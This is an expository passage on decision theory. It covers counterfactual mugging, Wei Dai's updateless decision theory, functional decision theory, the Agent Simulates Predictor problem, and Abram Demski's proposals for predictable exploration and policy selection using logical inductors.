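One of those observations made Demski more hopeful about counterfactuals. It concerns an agent that uses a logical inductor and plays the transparent game many times, exploring occasionally. A single trader with enough initial wealth can determine, by how it bets, whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes on seeing a full box. In both cases the agent becomes almost certain that it one-boxes when it sees a full box, because it really sees one only in rounds where it one-boxes. But the agent can get the missing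 evidence by running its own program on the sight of a full box and checking what it does. In rounds where the program two-boxes, the agent can look at the real large box and find it empty. Demski had not yet found an algorithm that learns its counterfactuals from this evidence.

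## Counterfactual mugging: choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the best policy was the one an agent would have chosen before it saw the boxes. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a problem that isolates this idea, because CDT and EDT give the same advice in it.

A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin, which lands tails. Omega tells the agent the result and asks for $100. It adds that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given the agent $10,000, provided it had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails. Omega predicts reliably and never lies. The agent had not heard of the game before the toss and will never meet Omega again.

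Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. A CDT agent refuses because paying has no good effects. An EDT agent also refuses, because it is already certain about the coin and paying is not a sign of anything that would make up for the loss. Before the toss, the calculation comes out differently. An agent whose policy is to pay on tails expects

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

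and an agent whose policy is to refuse expects nothing. Omega does not need to be perfect for this result. Paying is the better policy whenever Omega's predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time.

An agent that knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused to pay. Nesov ruled this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the toss. The question is whether the agent should pay even though it never promised to.

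EDT and CDT agents would both want to commit in advance to paying Omega, though they would later refuse to pay. An EDT agent would commit at any time before it learned how the coin had landed. A CDT agent would commit only before Omega had examined it to make the prediction, because afterwards it would regard the prediction as fixed. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls a plan choosable if it would be rational to pick it from a list of whole plans, and implementable if it would be rational to follow it at each step. For an EDT agent, the plan to pay Omega is choosable but not implementable.

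### Dai's updateless decision theory

Five months after Nesov's post, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a decision rule under which the agent pays. The post is the origin of updateless decision theory, though the name came later. It describes the agent as a program S that can read its own source code. The program receives an input X, a record of everything it has observed and remembers, and must return an output Y.

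The program S chooses its output Y by working out what would follow from returning it. Any other program that calls S with input X will receive Y, and any program that computes the same function by a different method will also return Y on that input. If Omega makes its prediction by running such a program, the prediction is a logical consequence of the agent's output, even though the output does not cause it. The agent treats the physical world as another program, with S embedded in it. Since the agent does not know which program describes its world, it considers a list of candidates.

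McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula. Let E be one way that all the candidate worlds might run, and U(E) its utility. Let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that E is what happens if the agent returns Y on input X. The agent returns the Y with the highest value of

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

Dai called M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and left its workings open.

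The agent uses X only to identify which case it is deciding about, and still considers the worlds that X rules out. In Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100 and gives heads and tails a weight of one half each, whatever it has seen. If it pays, it ends with $0 on the losing side and $10,100 on the winning side, for an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 on both sides. Paying is better by $4,950 on average, so the agent pays even when its input shows that it has lost the toss.

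An updateless agent can still use evidence, as another of Dai's examples shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic score rewards accurate probabilities. The agent's answer after a red first ball affects its score only in runs that begin with a red ball, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is also red. The best answer is therefore 4/9, which is also what ordinary updating gives. Counterfactual mugging is different because the agent's answer on tails also affects what it receives on heads.

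### From actions to policies

In 2010 Dai found that this rule can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, must each choose A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Copy 1 considers what would follow if its program returned A on input "1", but the result also depends on what the program returns on input "2". If the copy assumes that the program returns the same letter on both inputs, it expects to get nothing whether it chooses A or B, and the copies may well choose the same one.

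Dai's solution was to have the agent choose a whole policy f, which assigns an output to every possible input, and then look up the output for the input it has received. This version is called UDT 1.1, and the original is now UDT 1.0. The formula becomes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

In the example there are four policies:

| Output of copy 1 | Output of copy 2 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
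| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best. Since both copies run the same program, they break the tie in the same way, for instance by taking the first in alphabetical order. Copy 1 then returns A and copy 2 returns B. UDT 1.0 can also succeed if M makes copy 1 certain that copy 2 will choose B and copy 2 certain that copy 1 will choose A, but then whoever wrote M has already solved the coordination problem.

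*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a second example, which shows how UDT 1.0 can get stuck on an inferior option. An agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent thinks that its other choice is green with probability g, whatever it does now. Green is then worth 10g dollars and red 5(1 − g) dollars, so the agent presses red if g is below one third. If g is below one third on both occasions, it presses red twice. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies, so it presses green twice.

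Choosing a whole policy takes much more computation than choosing a single action. An agent with two actions and 20 possible observations has 2²⁰ policies, more than a million. Demski and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a powerful agent that settles every future choice in one calculation, so they still work with UDT 1.0.

### Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In Newcomb's problem with opaque boxes, the agent has only one possible observation, so its policy is its probability q of one-boxing. The agent that already knew q treated it as fixed, so it two-boxed. An updateless agent chooses q. The average payoff is highest at q = 1, so it one-boxes and receives $1,000,000. It also one-boxes if the predictor forecasts the action rather than q, with 99% accuracy, by the same calculation as an EDT agent that has not yet decided.

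The same reasoning works in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. If the policy is to cooperate with probability p, both players follow it, and each expects a payoff of 2p − p = p. The best policy is therefore p = 1, which gives each player 1, whereas the agents that knew their own strategy almost always defected. An updateless agent still defects against an opponent whose choice is unconnected to its policy, because cooperating then only lowers its own payoff by 1.

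These results do not contradict Demski's theorem that CDT and EDT agree for an agent that knows its own mixed strategy. The updateless agent evaluates its policies using beliefs that leave open which one it will follow. Supposing that it follows a particular policy can therefore change its beliefs about the prediction or about what its copy will do.

### What the agent still has to suppose

Updateless reasoning still needs some counterfactuals. The agent has to evaluate the supposition "my program outputs this policy" for every candidate policy, including those it will not choose, for which the supposition is logically impossible. Dai's theory handles these suppositions with the unspecified function M. Nate Soares has reported that Dai hoped to derive M from the ordinary conditional probabilities of an agent that is uncertain about mathematics.

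Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, uses logical counterfactuals instead. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. It works from a diagram like the causal decision theorist's, with an added point F for the output of that function. Arrows run from F to everything that depends on it, including the agent's action, a copy's action and a predictor's forecast. The agent cuts the arrows leading into F, sets F to each possible output a, and compares

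EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F = a)) · U(o)

where o is an outcome and "do" stands for the cutting and setting. In Newcomb's problem, setting F to "one-box" changes both the action and the forecast, so the agent one-boxes. In CDT the cut comes further along, at the physical action, so the forecast stays as it was.

In his review, *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how to compute what would follow from the impossible supposition that a given function has a different output. Physical experiments can show which of two variables causes the other, but no comparable method shows which mathematical facts would change under that supposition.

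Demski and colleagues instead write UDT 1.1 with ordinary conditional probabilities. The agent picks the policy π with the highest value of E(u | my policy is π), where u is utility and the probabilities come from the agent's prior, its beliefs before any evidence arrives. As long as the agent does not know which policy it will choose, conditioning on a policy does not contradict what it knows.

Conditioning on policies also removes a well-known failing of EDT. In the scandal letter case, an EDT agent paid because paying was evidence that there was no scandal. But before any letter arrives, a policy of paying is not evidence about whether there is a scandal. Its main effect is to cause the letter to be sent whenever there is no scandal, so an updateless agent refuses to pay.

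A further argument for conditional probabilities is that no real agent follows an ideal decision theory exactly. Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma aim at the same ideal but take different shortcuts because their computing power is limited, so their programs are different functions. An FDT agent that sets its own output leaves the other agent's output unchanged, so it defects. Drawing the ideal theory as a common cause of both programs does not help, because setting the agent's output cuts the arrow from the ideal. An agent that uses conditional probabilities cooperates as long as the two actions match often enough. A defender of FDT can reply that both agents may follow the ideal exactly on a problem this simple. That would restore cooperation, but only between agents that run the same function on the problem.

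If an agent uses conditional probabilities and its prior gives a policy almost no chance, it judges that policy by the strange circumstances in which it would follow it, like the agent that would turn right only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. If the prior includes enough mathematics to work out what the program will do, the other policies have probability zero, and conditioning on them again gives 0/0. Updateless reasoning therefore fits Demski's claim that only one notion of counterfactual is available. The agent can use the same conditional probabilities as before, and it does better because it applies them to whole policies before it knows its choice. It also needs a prior that leaves it uncertain about itself.

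### Whether an agent would keep its decision rule

In the discussion of Nesov's post, Yudkowsky defended paying Omega by drawing on his work on AI systems that can rewrite themselves. He argued that any agent that refuses in such cases would modify itself into one that pays. An agent that expects offers like Omega's gains $4,950 per toss on average from the change. A decision theory seems flawed if it leads its followers to abandon it.

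This argument takes a CDT agent only part of the way to UDT. The agent sees a benefit in changing how it responds only to predictions made after the change. If Omega examined it last week, the agent regards that prediction as settled and rewrites itself to refuse to pay in that case. It therefore ends up with a rule that depends on when each prediction was made.

Demski and colleagues asked the opposite question, whether an updateless agent would ever want to change. They treat a policy as a table that lists an action for every observation, and some of the actions rewrite entries in the table. Every policy that includes rewriting has an "effective" version, which behaves identically from the outside but rewrites nothing. For example, if the original policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, the robot in the effective version only pretends to solder, and its table already contains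 the new entries.

The first theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective version. A policy with rewriting therefore has the same expected utility as its effective version. A UDT 1.1 agent can already choose the effective version, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything at once and never has to trust its later decisions. A realistic agent leaves some of its thinking for later, so it must trust choices it cannot yet predict. Their other two theorems are therefore about UDT 1.0. One rules out coordination failures like the one with the red button by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when judged alone. Under this assumption and fairness, the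 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But they concede that the assumption is "bold and unjustifiable", and the agent's trust in itself follows from it almost directly.

The third theorem comes closer to real trust, because the agent knows that its later action will be whatever UDT 1.0 recommends without knowing which action that is. The theorem assumes that each self-modification changes only one entry in the table and doesn't force a further modification. The proof starts from the fact that making a self-modification is as good as pretending to make it when the new entry is already in place. Pretending with that entry in place is no better than taking the best ordinary action now and having the best possible entry later. The agent expects its later choice to be as good as that best entry, so some ordinary action does at least as well as the self-modification.

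This last step requires the agent to know, or overestimate, the value of a choice it has not yet made. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe all three theorems as sketches. The theorems also measure everything by the agent's prior, so an agent with a bad prior would keep its rule as firmly as one with a good prior.

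### Paying for a world that did not happen

The obvious objection to paying Omega is that the agent knows the coin landed tails. One reader commented under Nesov's post that the agent would have agreed to pay when the chances were even, but now the probability of tails is one and that of heads is zero. An agent is supposed to update its beliefs on new information, and doing so here saves it $100.

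Two other readers independently devised a symmetrical version of the game to answer this. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 on either outcome, while an agent that ignores the other outcome gets nothing. This is a good reason to care about what one would have done if the coin had landed the other way, but it does not settle Nesov's case, in which an agent that pays on tails ends up $100 poorer.

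William MacAskill's example, called Bomb, has higher stakes than counterfactual mugging. An agent must take one of two boxes, and taking the right-hand box costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor errs once in 10²⁴ cases. The agent looks into the left-hand box and sees the bomb. Judged in advance, always taking the left-hand box saves $100 unless the predictor errs, in which case the agent dies. That is the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶. FDT therefore recommends taking the left-hand box even when the agent can see the bomb and will be killed by it.

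Defenders reply that agents with this policy almost never see a bomb. The dispute is partly about whether to assess patterns of behaviour or individual acts. Schwarz says that Yudkowsky and Soares call a pattern of behaviour rational if it is good for the agent that has it. He judges the act in the agent's actual situation, so he would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

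Choosing from the prior also makes the agent's behaviour depend on possibilities that its evidence has ruled out. Another reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose that, by the agent's prior, it will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise play Omega's game. A policy of paying has an expected value of 4,950(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing has one of 10,000p dollars, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Most people who had met Omega would then consider No-mega far less likely than Omega, but an updateless agent must keep using its original value of p, even when it knows it won't meet No-mega.

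Evidence matters again if the predictor takes it into account. Demski and colleagues describe a version in which the coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails. Suppose Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same practice tosses. The agent should then pay if the probability of heads, given the practice tosses, is below 10/11. After nine heads in ten tosses the probability is 10/12, so the agent pays. After ten heads in ten it is 11/12, so the agent refuses. If Omega instead pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should pay whatever the tosses show. An updateless agent thus acts on a piece of evidence when its choice after seeing that evidence doesn't affect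 what it gets after seeing different evidence.

These calculations require a good enough prior. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about mathematics, has argued that this requirement is a basic difficulty. Learning helps an agent act well in the world it is in. But once its choices depend on what it has learned, it no longer coordinates with the versions of itself that would have learned something else. This conflict arises for every piece of information, including mathematical facts such as whether a distant digit of π is odd. An agent could update on only some kinds of information, but Soto sees no simple rule for choosing which kinds. The agent cannot learn everything before deciding what to use, because that decision would then depend on everything it had learned.

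Soto also considers updatelessness risky because it relies on early beliefs. An agent that stops revising its plans after a few seconds' thought may have overlooked something important, and two such agents may each rush to commit before learning about the other. He thinks the problem remains under proposals for "open-minded" updatelessness, which lets an agent take account of possibilities it had never considered. He therefore doubts that very advanced AI systems would all be updateless to the same high degree, or that they would cooperate easily even if they were.

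Yudkowsky replied that updatelessness never requires an agent to avoid information. The agent can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. This is right for an agent that can work out its best policy from the prior, because that policy already specifies how to respond to each fact it might learn. The difficulty Soto raised is for agents that cannot do this in advance and have to learn about the world to find out which policies are good.

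### Policies and acts as separate questions

Philosophers had discussed a related idea before Nesov and Dai. Under Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, an agent that has adopted a good plan can rationally carry it out, even when a later step looks worse than an alternative. A resolute agent would pay Omega if it had planned to. But the agent in Nesov's problem never made a plan, so an updateless agent has to follow the plan it would have made. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory comes closer to this, because it tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do.

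Some philosophers think that updateless and standard theories do not really disagree. Daniel Herrmann, for example, holds that UDT is about which policy is best, while CDT and EDT are about which act is best. On this view, the best policy includes paying Omega, but the best act once the coin has landed tails is to refuse. Causal decision theorists make the same distinction in Newcomb's problem between the disposition to one-box and the act of one-boxing.

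Demski has since argued against this division. He distinguishes between advising an agent that is already in a situation and designing an agent to put into one. For a designer, a decision problem is a process that can consult the agent at several points and then produces a result. In counterfactual mugging, the process consults the agent on tails to see whether it pays, and on heads it consults the same agent about tails to make the prediction. When the designer runs different agents through the whole process, the agent that pays does better on average.

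To make the comparison fair, Demski requires the agent's beliefs to match what really happens in the problem. The looser of the two versions he considers lets a predictor imagine the agent seeing something that never occurs. The stricter version requires even the imagined agent to know that it might be imaginary, which can give an agent that updates in the ordinary way all the information it needs to choose well. Demski prefers the looser version because it seems to cover more problems, though he allows that the two may be equivalent. He also concedes that UDT requires someone to supply the agent with a prior, whereas CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs.

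His other argument starts from agents in nature. An animal's heart, teeth and search for food all serve common purposes, and he thinks an agent's decisions should too. An agent that refuses to pay on tails saves $100 there but misses out on $10,000 on heads, so its decisions work against each other.

Demski allows an exception for an agent that cares only about money in the real world and treats how the coin landed as part of the question of what it values. Refusing to pay on tails would then not be a conflict within the agent, because heads and tails would correspond to different goals. An agent that treats every fact this way updates on everything, while one that is certain of its goals updates on nothing. Demski has not worked out the details of this view.

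## A predictor the agent can simulate: exploring where others can see it

An updateless agent chooses its policy while it is still unsure what it will do. To disregard a coin toss, it can use the probabilities it had before the toss. Mathematical facts are harder to disregard, because an agent learns them just by thinking, and they include facts about its own program and any program that predicts it. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent ends up poorer because it has worked out too much.

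### Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, proposed the problem in April 2010, drawing on Prisoner's Dilemma examples that Wei Dai and others had discussed. Vladimir Slepnev, a frequent writer on LessWrong, published it in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor is a program with much less computing power than the agent. It cannot run the agent's whole calculation, so it forecasts the choice from a short, general argument about how the agent reasons. The agent can run the predictor's entire program and see the forecast before choosing.

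If the agent simulates the predictor, it knows the forecast before it chooses. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the forecast is, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything, because the agent two-boxes in either case. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A slower agent that could not simulate the predictor might have taken one box and left with $1,000,000.

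One reader of Slepnev's post thought the problem contradicted itself, because the prediction depends on the agent's choice when we work out the prediction but is fixed when we work out the choice. Both are true. The prediction would have been different if the agent had a different program, but the agent has already computed the prediction and cannot find any way to change it.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) formalizes the problem with two programs that search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that whatever PA proves about such programs is true. The agent goes through the payoffs $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0 in that order, looking for a proof that one of its actions yields that amount, and takes the first action for which it finds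 one. The predictor fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes.

If the agent uses ZFC and the predictor has time to search through all the relevant proofs in PA, the agent one-boxes. It can prove that the box is full exactly when it takes one box, so it finds no proof of $1,001,000 and then finds that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If the two methods are swapped, the agent has more time but weaker axioms, and its search is long enough to reproduce the predictor's entire calculation. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the best it can prove is that two-boxing yields $1,000. The agent takes both boxes either way, and the predictor can prove this, so it leaves the box empty.

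A commenter under the post noted that the agent in the losing case cannot prove the predictor's axioms consistent, so one could argue that it is right to two-box. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves one-boxing would yield nothing and never proves that it would yield a million. The agent's bad choice rests on a proof about an action it does not take, as in the five-and-ten problem.

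### What surprise experiments teach

Replacing the proof searches with logical inductors makes the problem simpler. An inductor with enough time learns to trust stronger axioms, so the agent and the predictor differ only in how long they compute. Let Pₙ be an inductor's probabilities after n steps. Nisan Stiennon, who discussed the problem with Demski and Garrabrant, gives the payoffs in *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018) as

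U = 1,000,000 · Pₙ₋₁(agent one-boxes) + 1,000 if the agent two-boxes

The predictor stops one step before the agent and fills the box in proportion to its confidence that the agent will one-box.

Suppose the agent has been one-boxing for a long time and the predictor has come to expect it. Occasionally the agent explores by taking both boxes, at moments the predictor cannot foresee, and finds $1,001,000. It concludes that two-boxing pays $1,000 more and begins to two-box in ordinary rounds too. The predictor learns of the change and stops putting the $1,000,000 in the opaque box.

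Further exploration does not restore the money. If the agent one-boxes in a random 1% of rounds, the predictor's confidence in one-boxing stays near 1%, and the box holds $10,000 in every round. The agent observes that one-boxing pays $10,000 and two-boxing pays $11,000. These observations are accurate but show only what happens when the agent surprises the predictor. To choose well, the agent would have to see what each action pays when the predictor expects it, which is $1,000 for two-boxing and $1,000,000 for one-boxing.

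### Exploring predictably

Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) proposes to address the problem by letting the other agents foresee the experiments. If the predictor can tell that the agent will try two-boxing in a given round, it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000, whereas if it can tell that the agent will try one-boxing, the agent gets $1,000,000. The agent would learn to one-box by repeating these experiments.

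Demski saw two difficulties. The first is that an agent that can foresee its own exploration already knows, when it compares its options, which action it will take. It then gives the other actions a probability close to zero, and its expectations about them can again be undefined or absurd, which is the problem exploration was supposed to prevent.

The other difficulty arises in games. If an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma sees that the agent is about to cooperate, the opponent can defect and get 2, leaving the agent with −1. The agent then learns from its experiments that cooperation goes badly, so it defects.

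Demski added in the comments that an agent that experiments predictably with single actions also fails to learn when to randomize. In matching pennies, for example, it loses whether it predictably shows heads or tails, so it doesn't learn from either experiment that it could win half the time by tossing the coin.

To deal with exploitation, Demski proposed exploring over policies instead of actions. A reader reached a similar idea by thinking about links between programs. An agent links its action to a quantity by computing that quantity and responding to the result, and it breaks its link with a predictor by doing the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts. A good policy would form links that help the agent, such as one with a cooperative partner, and break links that hurt it, such as the one with Death in the Death in Damascus problem. Ordinary exploration breaks both kinds, because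 it makes the agent harder to predict even when being predictable would help it.

### NicerBot

The set of all policies is too large for an agent to search. For simultaneous-move games, Demski suggested searching only the rules that turn an estimate of the other player's action into a probability for the agent's own. His example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is NicerBot, which estimates the probability that the other player will cooperate, then cooperates with that probability plus a small ε.

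Take ε = 0.05 and suppose that NicerBot's estimate is accurate. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, NicerBot cooperates with probability q + 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. With the payoffs used earlier, the opponent expects

2(q + 0.05) − q = q + 0.10

so cooperating more often pays, until q reaches 0.95 and NicerBot is certain to cooperate. Beyond that point the opponent gets 2 − q, which falls as q rises.

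| Opponent's probability of cooperating | NicerBot's probability | Opponent's payoff | NicerBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The opponent does best at 0.95, where it gets 1.05 and NicerBot gets 0.90. Mutual defection would give each of them 0.

The extra 0.05 matters when two NicerBots meet. If each copied the other's probability of cooperating, they could settle at any shared probability, including zero. Because each aims for 0.05 more than the other, they can settle only when both always cooperate. If they started at zero and took turns revising their probabilities, they would get there in 21 steps.

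An agent that explores predictably over policies would occasionally become NicerBot, and the other player would see this and cooperate. The agent would find that it does better as NicerBot and would adopt that as its normal policy.

Demski pointed out that many opponents would defect against NicerBot, including CDT and EDT agents that use a logical inductor to compare single actions. Such an opponent knows its own q and holds it fixed, like the agent that knew its own strategy in Newcomb's problem. NicerBot responds to q, not to the action the opponent draws, so defecting always looks better by 1.

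A cleverer opponent might refuse to cooperate with NicerBot to train the agent to be more generous. When the margin is ε, the opponent's best reply is to cooperate with probability 1 − ε, which gives it 1 + ε and the agent 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.4, the opponent gets 1.4 and the agent gets 0.2. The agent still prefers 0.2 to the roughly zero it gets from an opponent that keeps defecting, so it may learn to accept the worse terms.

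A reader replied that NicerBot is not exploitable in any strong sense, because it rarely cooperates with a defector. That is true of NicerBot itself, which loses at most 0.05 a round, but the agent can still be taught to choose a different policy. Demski left the problem open and accepted policy exploration as partial progress.

### Choosing a policy from early beliefs

That leaves the agent that foresees its own experiments. Demski's answer was to have it choose using the beliefs from an earlier stage of its logical inductor, say after k steps. It can then explore according to a sentence that refers to its own early price:

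"explore" is true exactly when Pₖ(explore) < ε

Let ε be 0.01. If the price of a share in this sentence is below one cent, the sentence is true, the share pays $1, and traders gain by buying. If the price is one cent or more, the sentence is false and traders gain by selling. The price therefore stays close to one cent, and over many rounds the sentence is true about 1% of the time. No trader at step k can tell which rounds those will be, but anyone who runs the inductor slightly longer can look up the price. Others with more time can therefore predict the agent's experiments, even though the agent can't when it chooses.

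An agent that made its whole decision this way would be less intelligent, because it would ignore everything it learned after step k. Demski avoided this loss by combining early decisions with exploration over policies. His December 2017 post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gives the algorithm for an agent with n steps of computing time. The algorithm uses a function f for which f(n) is much smaller than n.

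1. Run the inductor for f(n) steps. For each policy π on a list, find the expected utility conditional on choosing π. Choose the policy with the highest value, except when exploring.
2. Run the inductor for the full n steps, apply the chosen policy to the resulting probabilities Pₙ, and take the action that it gives.

For example, if f(n) were the square root of n, an agent with a million steps would choose its policy after a thousand, and that policy would determine how the agent uses what it learns during the remaining 999,000.

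The policies are programs, and the useful ones can be short because they rely on the inductor for most of the computation. One such program takes the action with the highest expected utility under Pₙ, so the agent can still choose to act as if the first step did not exist. Another, NicerBot, needs only the probability that the other player will cooperate.

The list of policies grows with n so that it eventually includes the best one, but it must grow slowly. If the agent added many untested policies at once, the policy with the highest estimate would usually be one it had overrated. With slow growth, if the top policies keep doing worse than estimated, a trader can profit by betting against them, which corrects the estimates. Demski thought a suitable rate probably exists but did not work it out.

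Policy selection solves the five-and-ten problem the same way ordinary exploration does. The agent tries each policy often enough to learn its payoff, and ends up taking the $10.

### The simulated predictor again

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor now has more than f(n) steps but fewer than n. This gives it time to work out which policy the agent has chosen, and the agent later has time to work out what the predictor did.

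When the agent chooses its policy, it cannot yet compute what is in the box. It has learned from other rounds that the predictor's forecasts match the chosen policies. It therefore expects the box to be full conditional on a policy of one-boxing, and empty conditional on a policy of two-boxing. The agent that compared actions after n steps already knew the contents, so its expectation did not depend on which action it considered.

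Suppose the predictor fills the box in proportion to its trust, as in Stiennon's formula. A policy of one-boxing with probability q then earns 1,000 + 999,000q dollars on average, as it did for the agent that knew its own strategy. That agent had to treat q as given, but this one chooses q, so it sets q = 1 and receives $1,000,000.

If the predictor fills the box whenever it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent's best policy is to one-box just over 95% of the time. The box is then always full, and the agent also takes the $1,000 in nearly 5% of cases, for an average of about $1,000,050. In the other cases, the agent follows its policy and leaves the $1,000 behind, even though it has calculated that both boxes contain money.

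Agents that search for proofs have no equivalent of this method. In the discussion under *Predictable Exploration*, one participant considered an agent that stops thinking early and one-boxes while the predictor can still prove what it will do. To see that stopping is wise, the agent would need a moment early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning, but late enough for the agent to know that the predictor makes no mistakes. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it very unlikely that such a moment exists. A logical inductor probably does have such a moment, because it can learn to trust a predictor from experience without proving that the predictor's axioms are sound.

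### A coin made of mathematics

Policy selection also allows an agent to pay in a harder version of counterfactual mugging. Omega looks at a distant digit of π instead of tossing a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100. If it is even, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had the digit been odd.

The digit is odd, and the agent has enough computing time to check. With an ordinary coin, the agent could go back to its beliefs before the toss. But the digit of π was always odd, so an updateless agent whose prior already contained all of mathematics would assign zero probability to an even digit and refuse to pay. Policy selection instead uses the agent's beliefs after f(n) steps. If the agent cannot yet compute the digit, it considers odd and even equally likely, so it adopts a policy of paying, which is worth $4,950 on average. It follows that policy and pays even though,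 after n steps, it knows that the digit is odd.

Paying is the better policy as long as the agent's early probability for an even digit is above 100/10,100, or just under 1%. The method fails for digits that the agent has already computed when it chooses its policy, because it then sees only the cost of paying.

The letter about the scandal is an easier problem, known as XOR ("exclusive or") Blackmail. The sender writes when either there is a scandal or the agent would pay, but not both. The agent, judging by its early beliefs, refuses to pay, as an updateless agent would, because a policy of paying only attracts more letters. Demski noted that the formal set-up takes some care, because the researcher has to simulate an agent that has received the letter even in cases where no one sends it.

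### How early to decide

All these results depend on f, and the agent learns more slowly when f grows slowly. The results describe what the agent does in the limit as n grows, so they don't guarantee anything about a single problem of a given size.

If the agent decides too early, it relies on poor beliefs. Demski returned to this point in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), writing that logical induction guarantees essentially nothing about beliefs after a short run. The agent could choose a policy of thinking longer before it commits to anything important, but it would need to know how bad its early beliefs are to see the value of waiting.

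If the agent decides too late, it already knows the digit of π or the contents of the box. Demski considered this a trade-off, because an agent that wants to pay even when the mathematical coin is easy to compute has to take stranger possibilities seriously. Suppose Omega uses the parity of 7 × 8 as its coin. To treat it like a fair coin, the agent must choose its policy before it can multiply, and it may then be equally confused about what Omega will do.

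For some problems, no choice of f is early enough. Demski imagined an agent whose creator wants it to plant flowers but gives it an unrelated goal. The creator studies the agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant, but it prefers planting to never existing. If it doesn't know whether it exists when it chooses its policy, the problem is like Agent Simulates Predictor, and the agent chooses to plant. But a designer might reasonably give the inductor axioms about the agent, or data from its sensors, at the start. The agent could then infer that it exists before choosing a policy, and would see no reason to plant.

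Readers of the post looked for ways to avoid choosing f. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide at once how to respond. Demski replied that the agent's initial beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise a mugging. He also doubted that information divides neatly into facts to ignore and facts to use, and preferred to ask how the agent should respond to each piece of information.

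Another reader proposed an extra layer, in which the beliefs after f(f(n)) steps determine how the agent uses its beliefs after f(n) steps to choose a policy. Demski wanted instead to respect human intuitions about what an agent should be updateless about. An AI system that relied too much on early beliefs might hand control to beings we do not think exist, while one that relied too much on later knowledge might miss chances to cooperate. Soto agreed that extra layers protect the agent from learning too much, but pointed out that they base its decisions on a stage at which it knows even less. He thinks the problem has no general solution, though some choices of f may work well in the situations that people and machines encounter.

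### Demski's verdict

Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", though it solved more problems at once than any other trick he knew. He also reported that it fails on Troll Bridge, no matter how slowly f grows.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought policy selection looked very close to UDT2, a version of updateless decision theory in which policies are programs and the agent decides how long to think before choosing one. Demski answered that policy selection, unlike UDT2, can be defined precisely. The tradeoff is that the agent is only mostly updateless, to a degree set by f, and must keep its early choice unless the chosen policy happens to include a way to look for a better one. Demski had hoped for an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without coming into conflict with its earlier self, but he did not expect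 this approach to produce one.

Demski later added a section to the post explaining what policy selection implies for counterfactuals. Someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and see how each one does, but an agent inside the problem cannot, because it is one particular program and everything about the situation is already fixed. Demski had come to distrust theories that repair CDT with a special kind of counterfactual, because without a formal definition a theorist can build into the counterfactuals whatever they want the agent to conclude.

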